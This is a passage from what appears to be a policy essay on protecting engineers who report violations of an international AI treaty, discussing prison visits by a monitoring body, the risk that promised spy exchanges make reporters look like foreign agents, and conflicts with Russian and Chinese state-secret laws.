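The body could avoid giving the source away by asking to visit every AI researcher whom the government arrests, whatever the charge. Such a request would leave the chance at one in eight. The body would ask for a prisoner's release only after the prisoner had agreed in private. Some prisoners would refuse because they hoped for an acquittal or wanted to protect a colleague who had helped them. Once a court has convicted the engineer as the source, the objection is much weaker, since the government has already made up its mind. Lederberg's argument applies here too, because prosecuting the engineer suggests that the secret was real.

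### Would a promised exchange make reporters look like foreign agents?

A harder objection to answer is that promising a reporter a place in a spy swap could make the reporter look like a spy. Scher and colleagues warn that rewards for whistleblowers could look like paying citizens to defect, and this promise would look worse. A prosecutor could read the treaty's clause out in court and say that the engineer had been offered the same terms as a spy. Sutyagin was labelled a spy after his exchange even without such a clause.

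The objection matters less for duties that all members, including the engineer's own government, accept. Prison visits, a release deadline and suspended chip sales do not involve returning any spies. A treaty could therefore leave out exchanges and let the sponsor arrange one privately if everything else failed.

Negotiators could also limit protection to people who report to the monitoring body. Article X covers reports to any member government, so it would protect a Chinese engineer who went straight to American officials, which Beijing would call espionage. But the narrower rule would be dangerous for reporters as long as the monitoring body had to share everything it received with China, so negotiators would have to change the sharing rule first.

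Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree beforehand on what employees may disclose. An employee could describe a violation in general terms but not hand over a model, its code or its data. An engineer who kept to those limits could argue that their own government had authorised the report. That argument would probably fail in court today, because Russian and Chinese law both punish passing state secrets to an international body.

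Members could be required to exempt protected reports from such laws before the treaty takes effect. A government that meant to cheat might pass the exemption and then ignore it. But if a government refused to pass one, engineers would at least know that the treaty would not protect them before they reported anything.
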